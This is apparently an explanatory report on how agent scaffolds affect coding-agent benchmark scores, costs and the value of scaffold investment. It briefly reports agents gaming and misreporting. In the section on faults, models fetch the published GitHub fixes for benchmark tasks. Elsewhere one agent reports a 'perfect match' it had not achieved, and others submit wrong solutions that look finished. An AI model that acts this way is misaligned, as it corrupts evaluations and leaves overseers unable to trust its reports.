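METR usually tests models in two scaffolds of its own, and sceptics have asked whether Claude Code or Codex would give higher scores. One of METR's scaffolds, ReAct, is a minimal loop. The other, Triframe, makes one call to the model for advice before every action, some to propose actions and some to rate the proposals, then carries out the highest-rated one. In February 2026, METR published a comparison of ReAct with Claude Code, using Opus 4.5, and of Triframe with Codex, using GPT-5. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent completes half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people.

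Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Bootstrapping estimates how much a result depends on the particular tasks and attempts in a test, by repeatedly drawing random samples from the existing results, with some repeated and others left out, and recalculating both scores. Two identical scaffolds would produce a figure of about 50%, so the first comparison shows almost no difference. In the second, Triframe came out ahead in about 85% of samples, which leans towards METR's scaffold but falls short of the usual 95% standard. Neither percentage measures the size of a difference, and the tests could have missed a modest real advantage.

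METR had given Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens, and Claude Code's results had not clearly levelled off by then, so a larger budget might have improved them. METR therefore repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed.

METR lists other limits. Codex might work better with GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained for programming, than with GPT-5 itself. METR's adaptations of Claude Code and Codex were still rough, and it thinks small changes, such as telling the agent not to give up early, could bring moderate gains. Both products are also designed for use with a person present. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering to do more, although the tasks involved no user. Programmers who work alongside the agent may get more out of either product than METR's fully automatic tasks could show.

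In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found an even smaller role for the scaffold. They repaired or removed faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro, leaving 642, and ran three open-weight models on them in three scaffolds. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in the outcomes of individual attempts, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation between attempts that none of these explained.

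These percentages make the differences between scaffolds look smaller than they are. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so results vary a lot among attempts with the same scaffold, even when one scaffold is clearly better. On the same measure, the 34-point gap for Sonnet 4.5 would account for only about 12% of the variance. In Dan and colleagues' test, average scores ranged from 92.2% to 95.2% across scaffolds.

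The model's share was small because the models were close in strength. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 averaged within a point of each other, and both solved over 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left little room for improvement. The third model, Inkling, was weaker and more sensitive to the scaffold. It solved 84.1% of the tasks in Pi and 91.6% in OpenCode, another open-source scaffold. Of the 51 hardest tasks, it solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode. The overall figure of 0.3% would be a poor guide for a team that uses a model like Inkling.

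### Differences that disappear on a second run

Models don't give the same answers every time, so a difference of a few points may have nothing to do with the scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* tests this by repeating identical runs. It covers seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, the minimal scaffold from the SWE-bench team. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Rerunning the same scaffold also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

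On another 445 tasks from the same benchmark, which were mostly easier, eight of the twelve differences between scaffolds were almost certainly below five points. A single run can be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode were almost level in the first run. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

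Small tests can also miss real effects. With 45 tasks, a true difference of 13 points would be statistically significant only about half the time. Many published comparisons run a few dozen tasks once, so a five-point gain or a finding of no difference in such a test is weak evidence.

### Faults that cost many points

Faults can often explain the largest gaps, which are too big to be due to chance. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) connects general-purpose scaffolds to a set of software repair tasks through an adapter, a piece of code that gives the agent its workspace and collects the finished repair. One scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one. This 54-point gap is larger than any on the Princeton leaderboard, and it came only from the change of adapter.

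Widely used scaffolds also have faults that hurt performance. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks and read many of the run records to find out why agents failed. One of the scaffolds, Pi, sets no time limit on commands by default. In 34 runs, the agent started a command that never finished and waited for it until the whole task timed out.

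In one of these runs, Kimi K3 had to move some text in an image. It started an image editor without a command to close it afterwards, and the agent did nothing more before the 40-minute deadline. Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, an agent framework that stops a command after five minutes. There it received a timeout message, worked out that its script had never closed the editor, and finished the task in 11 minutes. The model had the ability to recover in both cases, but only openJiuwen returned a message showing that something was wrong. A time limit is easy to add, and even Lieret and colleagues' 60-line agent has one.

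OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, had the opposite problem. It stops an agent that keeps repeating a failing action, and it ended 55 runs this way. In 48 of them, Kimi K3 had repeatedly left out a required part of an edit command. A clearer error message or a warning before the run ended might have saved some of these runs.

OpenCode has a fault that affects only some models. With Qwen3.8-27B, it scored eight to nine points below the other two scaffolds in *What Does a Harness Buy?* Some of the model's responses hit the length limit. When this happened, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode ended the attempt, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. Results improved when the researchers repeated the affected tasks with a higher limit, though this could have been due to chance. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did not have this problem, and on the hardest tasks it scored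 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent.

A scaffold can also score well by giving the model access to published answers. In early runs with internet access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the real fix from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, in 71% of their attempts. The researchers discarded those runs and cut off network access. If only one scaffold has a web tool, a comparison on public tasks may partly measure which agent can look up the answer.

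### What extra parts add to a working scaffold

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, avoided most of these problems by changing one part of a single scaffold at a time. They found that the value of compaction and similar ways of managing the context depends heavily on the size of the context window. On SWE-bench Verified, averaged over four models, it had these effects:

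| Context window | Attempts that ran out of room without management | Gain from management |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 79% | 35.7 points |
| 128,000 tokens | 9% | 2.7 points |

The gain comes mostly from keeping the agent running. With a small context window and no management of its contents, most attempts stopped before the agent had edited anything. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) found a similar effect with a 20,480-token window. A scaffold that shortened old results and responded to stalled work solved 72 of 169 tasks, while a version that kept the full history solved 43.

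These large effects matter more to a team that runs a small model on its own hardware, where a long context is expensive, than to a team that rents a leading model with a context window of up to a million tokens. When Li and colleagues ran Kimi K3 in openJiuwen on 63 difficult command-line tasks, the scaffold had to compress the history for only one of them.

Planning tools and special file tools help some models much more than others. In Fan and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench Verified, a planning list raised the success rate of the weakest model, Nemotron-3 30B, from 13.6% to 25.2%. It slightly lowered the rates of the two strongest models but cut their costs by about 30% because they spent less time rechecking finished work.

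Nemotron-3 30B's score fell from 25.2% to 10.2% when it had only a command line instead of file tools, apparently because it kept calling tools that didn't exist. But the largest Nemotron model's score rose from 65.8% to 69.4% without the file tools, at less than half the cost, because it could combine several operations in one command.

Asking a model to check its work again may add little if the scaffold gives it no new evidence. On 54 of the 63 command-line tasks, openJiuwen asked Kimi K3 to recheck every requirement before finishing. In the paired runs that Li and colleagues read, this request never decided the outcome. In one task, Kimi had to design a simple game console whose picture matched a reference exactly. It compared the wrong frames and reported a perfect match. When asked to recheck, it spent seven more turns repeating the same comparison and reported a perfect match again.

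This is consistent with the success of Anthropic's separate evaluator, which opened the application and clicked through it. A scaffold helps most when it gives the model information it would otherwise lack, such as an error message or the fact that a button does nothing. Models can usually act on such information themselves. In ten pairs of runs that Li and colleagues examined in detail, the model started 180 of the 192 responses to failures without prompting from the scaffold.

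### When the best scaffold depends on the model or the task

A scaffold with no obvious fault can work well for one model and badly for another. Li and colleagues' results on Terminal-Bench 4, the source of the 63 command-line tasks, include some of the largest reversals.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57% | 49% | 11% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 35% | 52% | 17% |
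| Pi | 30% | 60% | 11% |
| openJiuwen | 41% | 54% | 29% |
| The developer's own | 49% (Claude Code) | 56% (Codex) | not tested |

Claude did better than GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands, but GPT-6 Astra led by 30 points in Pi, so someone who tested in only one scaffold would choose a different model depending on which one they used. Part of the reason is that Pi has no default time limit on commands, which hurt GPT-6 Astra less because it set its own limit on more than half of its commands.

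Each figure comes from one run per task. Chance could easily explain GPT's 11-point advantage in Pi over OpenHands, but it could hardly explain Claude's 27-point loss. Kimi's score in Pi also partly reflects connection errors at the model's provider, which cut off turns in 25 of its runs. Kimi's lead in openJiuwen is more convincing because openJiuwen was its best scaffold on all three benchmarks. But Li and colleagues built the openJiuwen agent from the framework's parts, and on two of the benchmarks they set it to show the model how much time was left.

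A developer's own scaffold is a reasonable first choice, but it isn't always the best. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on two of the three benchmarks, while Codex didn't give GPT its highest score on any of them. *Harness-Bench* (2026), however, cites an earlier benchmark in which commercial models did best with their own developers' tools.

The evidence on Claude Code is mixed even for a single model. Zhang and colleagues report that Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, a gain of 9.5 points. METR tested the same model and found no gain from Claude Code over its minimal loop. The benchmark figures come from a public leaderboard rather than a controlled test, and METR's tasks are more varied. The standard scaffold may also have been a weaker baseline than ReAct.

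The type of task matters within programming too, so Hu and colleagues tested scaffolds on three kinds of programming task. Fan and colleagues found that file tools raised Mistral Medium 3.5's score by 23.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, where the agent has to find and change a few lines in a large project. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where much of the work is running commands, the same model scored 6.7 points higher without them. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has only 89 tasks, so the 6.7-point difference may be chance, but the 23.2-point difference is too large to dismiss.

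Far fewer studies have compared scaffolds outside programming. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) had agents convert the data from eight neuroscience papers into a common format. Claude Opus did not perform significantly differently in Terminus, a general scaffold, than in Claude Code, but GPT did worse in Terminus than in Codex. Newer models and better instructions improved the results for both. Starace's GAIA study also found that a scaffold's effect depended on the model. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better on web tasks in the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct.

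### The cost of solving a task

Scaffolds with similar success rates can use very different numbers of tokens. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, the scaffolds' success rates differed by at most eight points, and only the largest gap came close to statistical significance. But with Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens per solved task, about 40 times as many as Goose, which used around 28,000.

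The 40-fold figure is probably much too high. By a rough calculation from the published averages, Goose used only about 750 tokens per turn, compared with 26,000 for OpenCode. That is too few for a scaffold that resends the conversation with every call, so Goose's reported total probably leaves out most of the repeated text. Vats and Golev mention differences in counting as a possible cause but still treat the ratio as reliable. They counted tokens the same way for OpenCode and OpenHands, the third scaffold, and those totals differed by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8.

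Cost also isn't proportional to the number of tokens, because providers charge less for text that a model has recently processed. The provider of DeepSeek-V4-Flash charges about 3% of the normal price for this repeated input, while the provider of GLM-5.3-Flash charges 29%.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* takes these discounts into account. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive of the three scaffolds tested cost only 8% more per task than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much as OpenCode, with no detectable gain in success. Claude Code's instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens in every call, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent.

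A scaffold with a short prompt can still be expensive to run. DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent, which has the shortest prompt, because it took 141 steps per task there, compared with 104 in Claude Code. A cheaper scaffold can also perform better. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of the tasks in Pi at $4.66 per task and 52% in DeepSeek Harness at $19.94 per task.

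None of these figures includes the time people spend checking the work. Vats and Golev found that agents in Goose tended to stop when they were stuck, agents in OpenHands more often submitted wrong solutions that looked finished, and agents in OpenCode more often ran out of time. The success rates were similar, but a wrong solution that looks finished can take a person much longer to deal with than an agent that has stopped.

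### What a builder can expect

If a team already uses a strong model in a working scaffold, switching to a different general-purpose scaffold will probably change its success rate by less than about five percentage points, and may lower it. A larger gain is likely only if something specific is wrong, so it makes sense to read the failed runs before building anything. If many of them end in a hung command, a cut-off response or a full context window, a small repair could add ten points or more. If the model had all the information it needed and still reasoned badly, adding a planner or another reminder is less likely to help. Teams with small models or short context windows have more to gain from extra scaffold components.

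These benchmarks provide little evidence about scaffolds that connect a model to a company's own records, because every scaffold tested already has access to what the task requires. Giving an agent access to those records could improve its results by more than any difference in these studies.

For a team whose agent already works, lower costs may be worth more than extra successes. Suppose an agent handles 5,000 tasks a month at $4 each, and each additional success saves the company $20. A scaffold that raises the success rate by three percentage points produces 150 more successes, worth $3,000 a month, while one that halves the cost per task saves $10,000. The saving is also easier to confirm. Judging from the 445-task comparison, the team would need about 1,200 test tasks to detect a three-point gain reliably, but a few dozen should be enough to check whether the cost per task has halved.

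## Whether scaffolding can replace a better model, and for how long

Most of the comparisons so far keep the model fixed and change the scaffold. A team deciding whether to wait also needs to know how a scaffold's gain changes when the model improves, which the retention fraction, r, measures. If a good scaffold can make a small model perform as well as a larger one, the team may not need the next model, at least for some tasks.

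### The gain from a scaffold as models improve

An early measurement favoured training over scaffolds. In March 2024, METR published results for a series of agents on 195 fairly easy tasks, including small programming jobs, server repairs and questions that required web browsing. With METR's simplest scaffold, which offered only a command line and Python, the raw GPT-4 model succeeded about 5% of the time. The version OpenAI had post-trained by June 2023 succeeded 30% of the time, a gain of 26 percentage points before rounding.

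METR then kept that model and improved the scaffold in three stages. It first switched to OpenAI's own format for tool calls, then added tools for browsing and file editing, and finally had the agent propose eight actions at every step and carry out the one a specially trained model rated highest. Together these changes added 8 points, which was not statistically significant.

The comparison is somewhat biased against scaffolds. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so the 5% is probably too low and the estimated gain from training too high. METR also says it left out many obvious techniques. But outsiders had put serious work into a scaffold and gained much less than the developer had gained from post-training. Two ready-made scaffolds of the time, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than the simplest one.

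Estimating r requires comparing an older and a newer model in the same two scaffolds. Hu and colleagues found several such pairs on the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands scored 13.6 points more than the minimal mini-SWE-agent. With Claude 4 Sonnet, released three months later, its lead was 5.5 points, so r was about 0.4. SWE-agent kept a similar share of its lead, and a third scaffold kept about 0.7. The $100,000 scaffold in the earlier example takes two months to build and then earns $20,000 a month. If a new model arrived every three months, that scaffold would need an r of about 0.58 to break even, counting the building time. Of the three scaffolds from the leaderboard, only the third kept that much of its lead.

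Part of the decline occurred because mini-SWE-agent's score rose from 52.8% to 64.9%, which left less room for improvement. However, OpenHands' gain over mini-SWE-agent also fell as a share of mini-SWE-agent's failures, from 29% to 16%. These are leaderboard entries from different teams, so the estimates of r are rough.

Hu and colleagues also ran their own test, with five Qwen and five DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6 points (18 tasks) with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 points (eight tasks) with Qwen3.7-Max, though some of that drop could be chance. The DeepSeek models showed no steady trend. R1 gained little from OpenCode, V3 and V3.1 gained more, and V4-Pro gained almost nothing (34.3% against 33.7%). A model may be too weak to use a complicated scaffold at first, then improve enough within a few versions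 that it no longer needs one.

The pattern changed on more open-ended work. In ProgramBench, an agent has to write a complete program that behaves like an existing one that it can run and observe. On a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest models, such as Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. The results were similar on GitTaskBench, whose 54 tasks require an agent to work out how to use an existing code project. In these cases r was above 1, as it seems to have been in Anthropic's compaction tests.

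Hu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that repairing an issue follows a fairly fixed routine and usually changes only a few functions, so a strong model needs little guidance, while a program with tens of thousands of lines takes much more organising. The second is that developers may have trained their models on tasks like those in SWE-bench. If so, the advantage on ProgramBench may also fade once developers train on tasks like those in it.

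In a test that added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time, on all 200 ProgramBench tasks, file tools raised the scores of the two newest models by 4.6 and 3.5 points. Subagents designed for this kind of task raised them by 5.9 and 4.5 points. These subagents studied the original program, compared its output with the copy's and reviewed the result. Planning lists and stored instructions helped less. General subagents, with roles such as architecture design and test writing, lowered the scores. Compaction also lowered them, by 4.9 and 3.9 points, probably because it discarded details that the agent needed later. All the parts together added 7.4 and 6.2 points, most of the gain from using Claude Code.

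Two of the programs show how the fuller scaffold helped. In mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.7-Max ran the original version of jq, a data-processing tool, 133 times without covering its main functions, and its copy passed only 25% of the tests. In the fuller scaffold, it ran jq 43 times and its copy passed 68%. With calcurse, a calendar program, the model in mini-SWE-agent ran the original only three times before it started writing, and its copy passed 62% of the tests. The fuller scaffold led it to run calcurse 45 times, and its copy passed 75%.

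### A prediction that failed, and why it may have

Before collecting data, Starace published a prediction that the gap between the best and worst scaffolds would be smaller for leading models than for weaker ones. The test used questions from the first two levels of GAIA and three scaffolds. The first was a minimal loop, the second had the planner, actor and rater described earlier, and in the third the model wrote a plan that a fresh run of the same model carried out. Each of the five models attempted every question three times.

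The prediction failed on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest gap, 28 points. That figure excludes runs that ended early because Anthropic's service returned an error code that its client software couldn't read. This defect occurred when some Claude agents fetched web pages, and it affected only the two scaffolds with a planner. If the excluded runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because the questions that triggered the defect may have been harder than average.

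The minimal loop also used a web browser that the model had to operate step by step, while the other two scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. A gap between the loop and either of the others may therefore have little to do with planning. Starace notes that only the two scaffolds with a planner can be compared cleanly. The table gives the gaps at Level 2, in percentage points, with that comparison in the last column.

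| Model | All three scaffolds, defective runs count as failures | All three scaffolds, defective runs left out | The two scaffolds with the same tools, defective runs left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.7 | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.0 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.7 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

With the same tools, the smallest Claude model was by far the most sensitive to the scaffold and the largest was the least, as predicted. Haiku's gap was large mainly because it did worse in the scaffold with a written plan than in the minimal loop. Gemini fits the pattern less well, since it gained 11 points from the same scaffold. At Level 1, with the defective runs excluded, the gap across all three scaffolds also shrank as the Claude models got stronger, from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus.

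Starace suggests two explanations for the Level 2 result. A poor scaffold may leave more of a strong model's ability unused on harder questions, or strong models may have had too little room to improve at Level 1. The difference in tools explains the result at least as well. The study clearly shows that the choice of scaffold and tools can still change a leading model's score by 14 points or more, but it is weaker evidence that planners and raters become more useful as models improve.

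### Small models on a home computer

In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) tested four small models in five scaffolds on 18 office and programming tasks. The models had 0.75 to 4.7 billion weights, small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card. Wang and Huang created the tasks and one of the scaffolds, Mingbird. A program checked the files left after each run and scored the run from 0 to 100.

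Mingbird had the highest average at every model size. With the smallest model it scored 66, while the next best scaffold, Goose, scored 19. With the largest it scored 97, and the next best, Pi, scored 89. Mingbird's lead over the next best scaffold was therefore 47 points with the smallest model and 8 with the largest, but the gap between the best and worst scaffolds grew from 65 points to 82.

Wang and Huang explain why neither trend is reliable. The worst scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, ends a run if the model repeatedly fails to format its command correctly. Three of the four models kept failing at this, so mini-SWE-agent's score stayed near zero while the other scaffolds' scores rose, which widened the gap. The best scaffold, Mingbird, had almost no room left to improve, so its lead narrowed. The 3.7-billion-parameter model also came from a different family from the other three, so a change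 at that point could be due to the family instead of the size. The same problems could affect any study that looks for a trend across a few models, including the two above.

The designers of the Mingbird scaffold had expected its main advantage to come from six checks that stop an agent from finishing before the work is complete. Switching them off made no statistically detectable difference at any model size, but switching off a rule that blocks repeated tool calls lowered the smallest model's score by 41 points. In one task, that model sent Pi the same directory-listing command 274 times, got the same error each time, and stopped when its context window was full. When it ran in Mingbird, the scaffold disabled the repeated call and cleared most of the history, and the model finished the task with a score of 79.

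A rule like this probably has a low r, because larger models get stuck less often. In Pi, the smallest model's longest run of identical calls was typically 272, compared with 64 for the next size up. But someone who can only run a small model may need the rule for years.

Hu and colleagues, Starace, and Wang and Huang all turned off the models' extended reasoning, partly to save money or to keep the comparison even. People who use a leading model for difficult work usually leave it on. A model can also plan and check its work while it reasons, and Gai and colleagues found that longer reasoning could make up for a missing scaffold. The gains from scaffolding in all three studies may therefore be larger than a team would see with reasoning switched on, though none of the studies tested this.

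### What a larger model can still reach

A model with 0.75 billion weights scored 66 in the Mingbird scaffold, about as well as a model six times its size, which scored 63 in the OpenCode scaffold. But when Wang and Huang ran the small model again in the same set-up, it scored 50 and then 43, and the larger model scored 89 in a third scaffold, Pi. Whether a scaffold can replace a larger model therefore depends a lot on which scaffold the larger model uses.

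Whether scaffolding can replace a better model also depends on how many attempts each agent has. Suppose two agents face the same ten tasks. The first solves five of them every time and never solves the others, so its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 50%. The second is less reliable, with a 20% chance at every task and so a pass@1 of only 20%, but it can expect to have solved 59% of the tasks after four attempts at each task and 89% after ten.

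Researchers estimate pass@k from a fixed number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of its n runs at a task, the chance that k of those runs, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With two successes in 64 runs, for example, the estimate for ten attempts is 29%. The average over all tasks is the agent's pass@k.

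Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, used this measure to test whether an optimised scaffold makes a small model succeed more often at tasks it already solves occasionally or lets it solve new ones. They compared a small model in an optimised scaffold with a larger model in a plain scaffold.

The clearest result comes from LawBench, where the model must name the criminal charges from a description of a case. The plain scaffold shows the model a set of solved cases, while the optimised one prepares a memory from the same kind of examples and retrieves what is relevant to each new case. The small model has 20 billion weights and the larger one 120 billion.

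| Model and scaffold | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Small model, plain scaffold | 18.9% | 53% |
| Small model, optimised scaffold | 44.0% | 56% |
| Larger model, plain scaffold | 28.0% | 60% |

The small model led by 16 points with one attempt, but the larger model had overtaken it by 11 attempts. Most of the small model's improvement came from cases it could already solve occasionally. In 64 attempts, the optimised scaffold solved seven cases that the plain one never did, but failed four that the plain one had solved.

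The first column matters more for most users, because they can't tell which of 11 answers is right. The larger model's advantage of four cases out of 100 mainly helps people who can check the answers, such as a developer who collects successful runs as training data.

An optimised scaffold also helped the larger model, raising its single-attempt score from 28.0% to 38.7% in Kim and colleagues' tests. This gain is about 0.43 times the small model's, close to the lower estimates of r from the SWE-bench leaderboard. The small model still scored higher with its own scaffold, so on this benchmark a team could reasonably have chosen it and saved the cost of the larger one. On another benchmark, which tests whether a model can name the ingredients of a chemical reaction, the small model scored 9.6% with an optimised scaffold, while the larger model scored 16.9% with a plain one.

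### Hard tasks and missing evidence

HotpotQA is a set of questions whose answers require facts from more than one article. Across all the questions, a Qwen model with 8 billion weights and an optimised scaffold beat one with 32 billion weights and a plain scaffold on the first attempt. On the questions labelled hard, the smaller model did not beat the larger one at any number of attempts with either of the two selected scaffolds, or with any of the 40 scaffolds from one search.

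Kim and colleagues found a similar limit on AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated phone and web applications. They compared scaffolding with running the same model at a higher reasoning setting, so the test covers longer thinking, not a larger model. On the hard tasks, the optimised scaffolds at best matched the higher reasoning setting.

The differences are small in absolute terms. The published percentages imply 41 hard HotpotQA questions. The larger model solved 32 of them at least once in 128 attempts, while the small model solved 29 in the plain scaffold and 29 or 30 in the optimised ones. On AppWorld's 63 hard tasks, longer thinking reached 58 and the optimised scaffolds reached 56 and 58, up from 52. The 40 scaffolds were also all tested on the same 41 questions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 40 independent results would be. When Kim and colleagues repeated the search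 with more emphasis on hard questions, the small model's single-attempt score rose to 59.3%, almost equal to the larger model's 59.5%, but it still solved only 30 questions in 128 attempts.

In another case, a model with 20 billion weights and an optimised scaffold solved 89% of HotpotQA questions within 128 attempts, more than the 85.3% solved by a model with 120 billion weights and a plain scaffold.

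For example, one question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, George Litto. The plain scaffold searches twice, but the model's second query only restated the original question. The article on Litto never came up in 128 attempts, and the agent reported that its sources didn't mention the producer. In the optimised scaffold, the second query used the name from the first search. The agent then found the article in 125 attempts and answered correctly in 122.

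Extra attempts had been useless because the model never received the evidence. But a stronger model in a flexible loop might have found the better search on its own, which would have made the fix unnecessary.

An optimised scaffold can also depend on the tasks used to develop it. Kim and colleagues took the scaffold they had developed on LawBench and two other datasets and tried it on three new ones. In 64 attempts, its success rate was 6 to 11 points lower than the plain scaffold's. Its code chose a prompt by counting the possible labels and measuring their length. For Banking77, a set of customers' questions to a bank, it picked a prompt that allowed several answers, as a legal case might need. One customer wrote that they needed a new card and lived in the United States. The agent gave two labels and was marked wrong because the test accepted only one.

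### When an AI writes the scaffold

Kim and colleagues had a coding agent write their optimised scaffolds, using a method from *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026). The agent starts with a folder containing the code, scores and full run records of existing scaffolds. It chooses what to read, looks for the causes of failures, and writes one or more new scaffolds. A program tests these on a set of tasks and adds the results to the folder, and the agent starts again. A typical search tests about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

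The full records were essential. On a set of classification tasks, the typical scaffold scored 50.0% when the agent could read them and 34.6% when it saw only code and scores. Adding written summaries to the scores barely helped. Lee and colleagues think the method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents had improved enough.

On Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the search produced a scaffold that scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6. The best hand-built scaffold it started from had scored 74.7%, and Claude Code had scored 58.0%. One hand-built agent was listed at 81.8%, but Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce that score from its published code. The final score was measured on the same 89 tasks used in the search, so the 1.7-point improvement, less than two tasks, may not carry over to other tasks. Still, in a few hours the search automatically produced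 a scaffold that performed about as well as those several teams had spent much longer building.

Lee and colleagues found some evidence that a scaffold's gains can carry over to other models. Using one model, they searched for a scaffold for mathematics problems and found one that retrieves relevant solved problems from a library of more than 500,000 and shows them to the model. It raised that model's score on 200 new olympiad-level problems by 3 points, and raised the scores of four models not used in the search by about 5 points on average. This is promising for scaffolds that supply information, although an ordinary keyword search of the same library provided most of the gain.

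*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, in which scaffolds kept less of their gains when run with other models. Five leading models each tried to improve simple scaffolds for four kinds of task, in a total of 180 searches. The researchers then ran the finished scaffolds with two other models. On three of the four tasks, every scaffold kept only part of its gain. The fourth task began with a scaffold that didn't work, so any working replacement counted as a gain with every model.

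The searches helped much less when they started from a better scaffold. On Terminal-Bench, they fixed 13% of the remaining failures on average when they started from a simple loop, but only 2% when they started from OpenCode's agent. On GAIA, they fixed 16% when they started from OpenCode and 2% when they started from a better research agent. A team that already has a good scaffold can therefore expect to gain about one percentage point from this kind of search.

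A team with a poor scaffold might do just as well by downloading a better one as by having an AI optimise its own. The table compares the best average result of any AI optimiser with the best of five existing scaffolds, which Ursekar and colleagues ran unchanged with the same model. The optimiser's result is calculated from the gains they report.

| Task | Starting scaffold | Best AI-optimised scaffold | Best existing scaffold |
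|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (questions about business documents) | 34% | 78% | 73% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 46% | 76% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench | 24% | 45% | 61% |
| GAIA | 0% | 45% | 51% |

Some of the gains also came from using more compute. In one search on OfficeQA, Claude Opus 5 first had the agent answer each question three times and merge the answers, then later raised the number to four, five and six.

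Automatic search changes the investment calculation mainly by making scaffolds cheaper and faster to build. Suppose a team tests 60 scaffolds on 50 tasks each, at $2 a task. The search costs $6,000 and takes days instead of months. If the scaffold brings in $5,000 a month and a new model arrives every two months, its benefit is worth about $9,800 even if r is zero, so the team makes a profit. Under the same conditions, the team in the earlier example would have lost most of the $100,000 it spent on its scaffold, even though that scaffold brought in four times as much a month. But if the search improves an already good agent by only one point, worth perhaps $1,000 a month, it isn't worth $6,000.

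The team can also repeat the search when a new model comes out, and the new model may be better at it. Ursekar and colleagues tested five successive releases from Anthropic and five from OpenAI, dating from November 2025 to July 2026. In both series, the last model improved scaffolds much more than the first did. A release that makes an old scaffold obsolete may therefore also help the team find a better replacement.

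The method only works if a program can score the results. The scores seen during a search also tend to be too high, because the agent picks whichever scaffold happened to do best. In 115 of the 162 searches that Ursekar and colleagues could check, the chosen scaffold's score on new tasks was lower than the best score during the search. A team should keep some tasks out of the search and use them to compare the finished scaffold with a free one on success and cost.

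## Whether firms and researchers invest too little in scaffolding

People who favour building on current models often say that the field spends too little on scaffolds. They may mean that individual builders pass up scaffolds that would earn them more than they cost, by the break-even calculation. They may also mean that some scaffolds go unbuilt even though their total benefit to society exceeds their cost, which can happen when every team has judged its own interests correctly.

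Firms can invest too little in scaffolding when rivals can copy it. Suppose a scaffold costs $100,000 to build and would bring its builder $90,000, while rivals could copy it for almost nothing and together gain $250,000. The builder would decline, leaving the companies $240,000 worse off in total than if it had gone ahead. Competition can also lead firms to spend too much. If ten companies each build nearly the same scaffold, mainly to take customers from one another, all ten may profit even though one or two scaffolds would have served the customers almost as well.

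Copying matters much less to a company that uses a scaffold only for its own work. An insurer whose agent processes claims gets the savings whether or not a rival has a similar agent. If the insurer spends too little, it has probably either misjudged the benefit or failed to find the engineers. The gap between private and social benefit mostly affects companies that sell agents and people who publish their results.

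### What a company that sells agents can keep

A scaffold is hard to keep secret. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's source code, but the program runs on customers' computers in a compressed form that people can partly read. The programmer Armin Ronacher examined this code for *Better Models* (2026) and listed many of the errors that Claude Code repairs in a model's tool calls. A model's developer can also train it to do what a successful scaffold does. All the scaffold builder's rivals then get the improvement when they switch to the new model.

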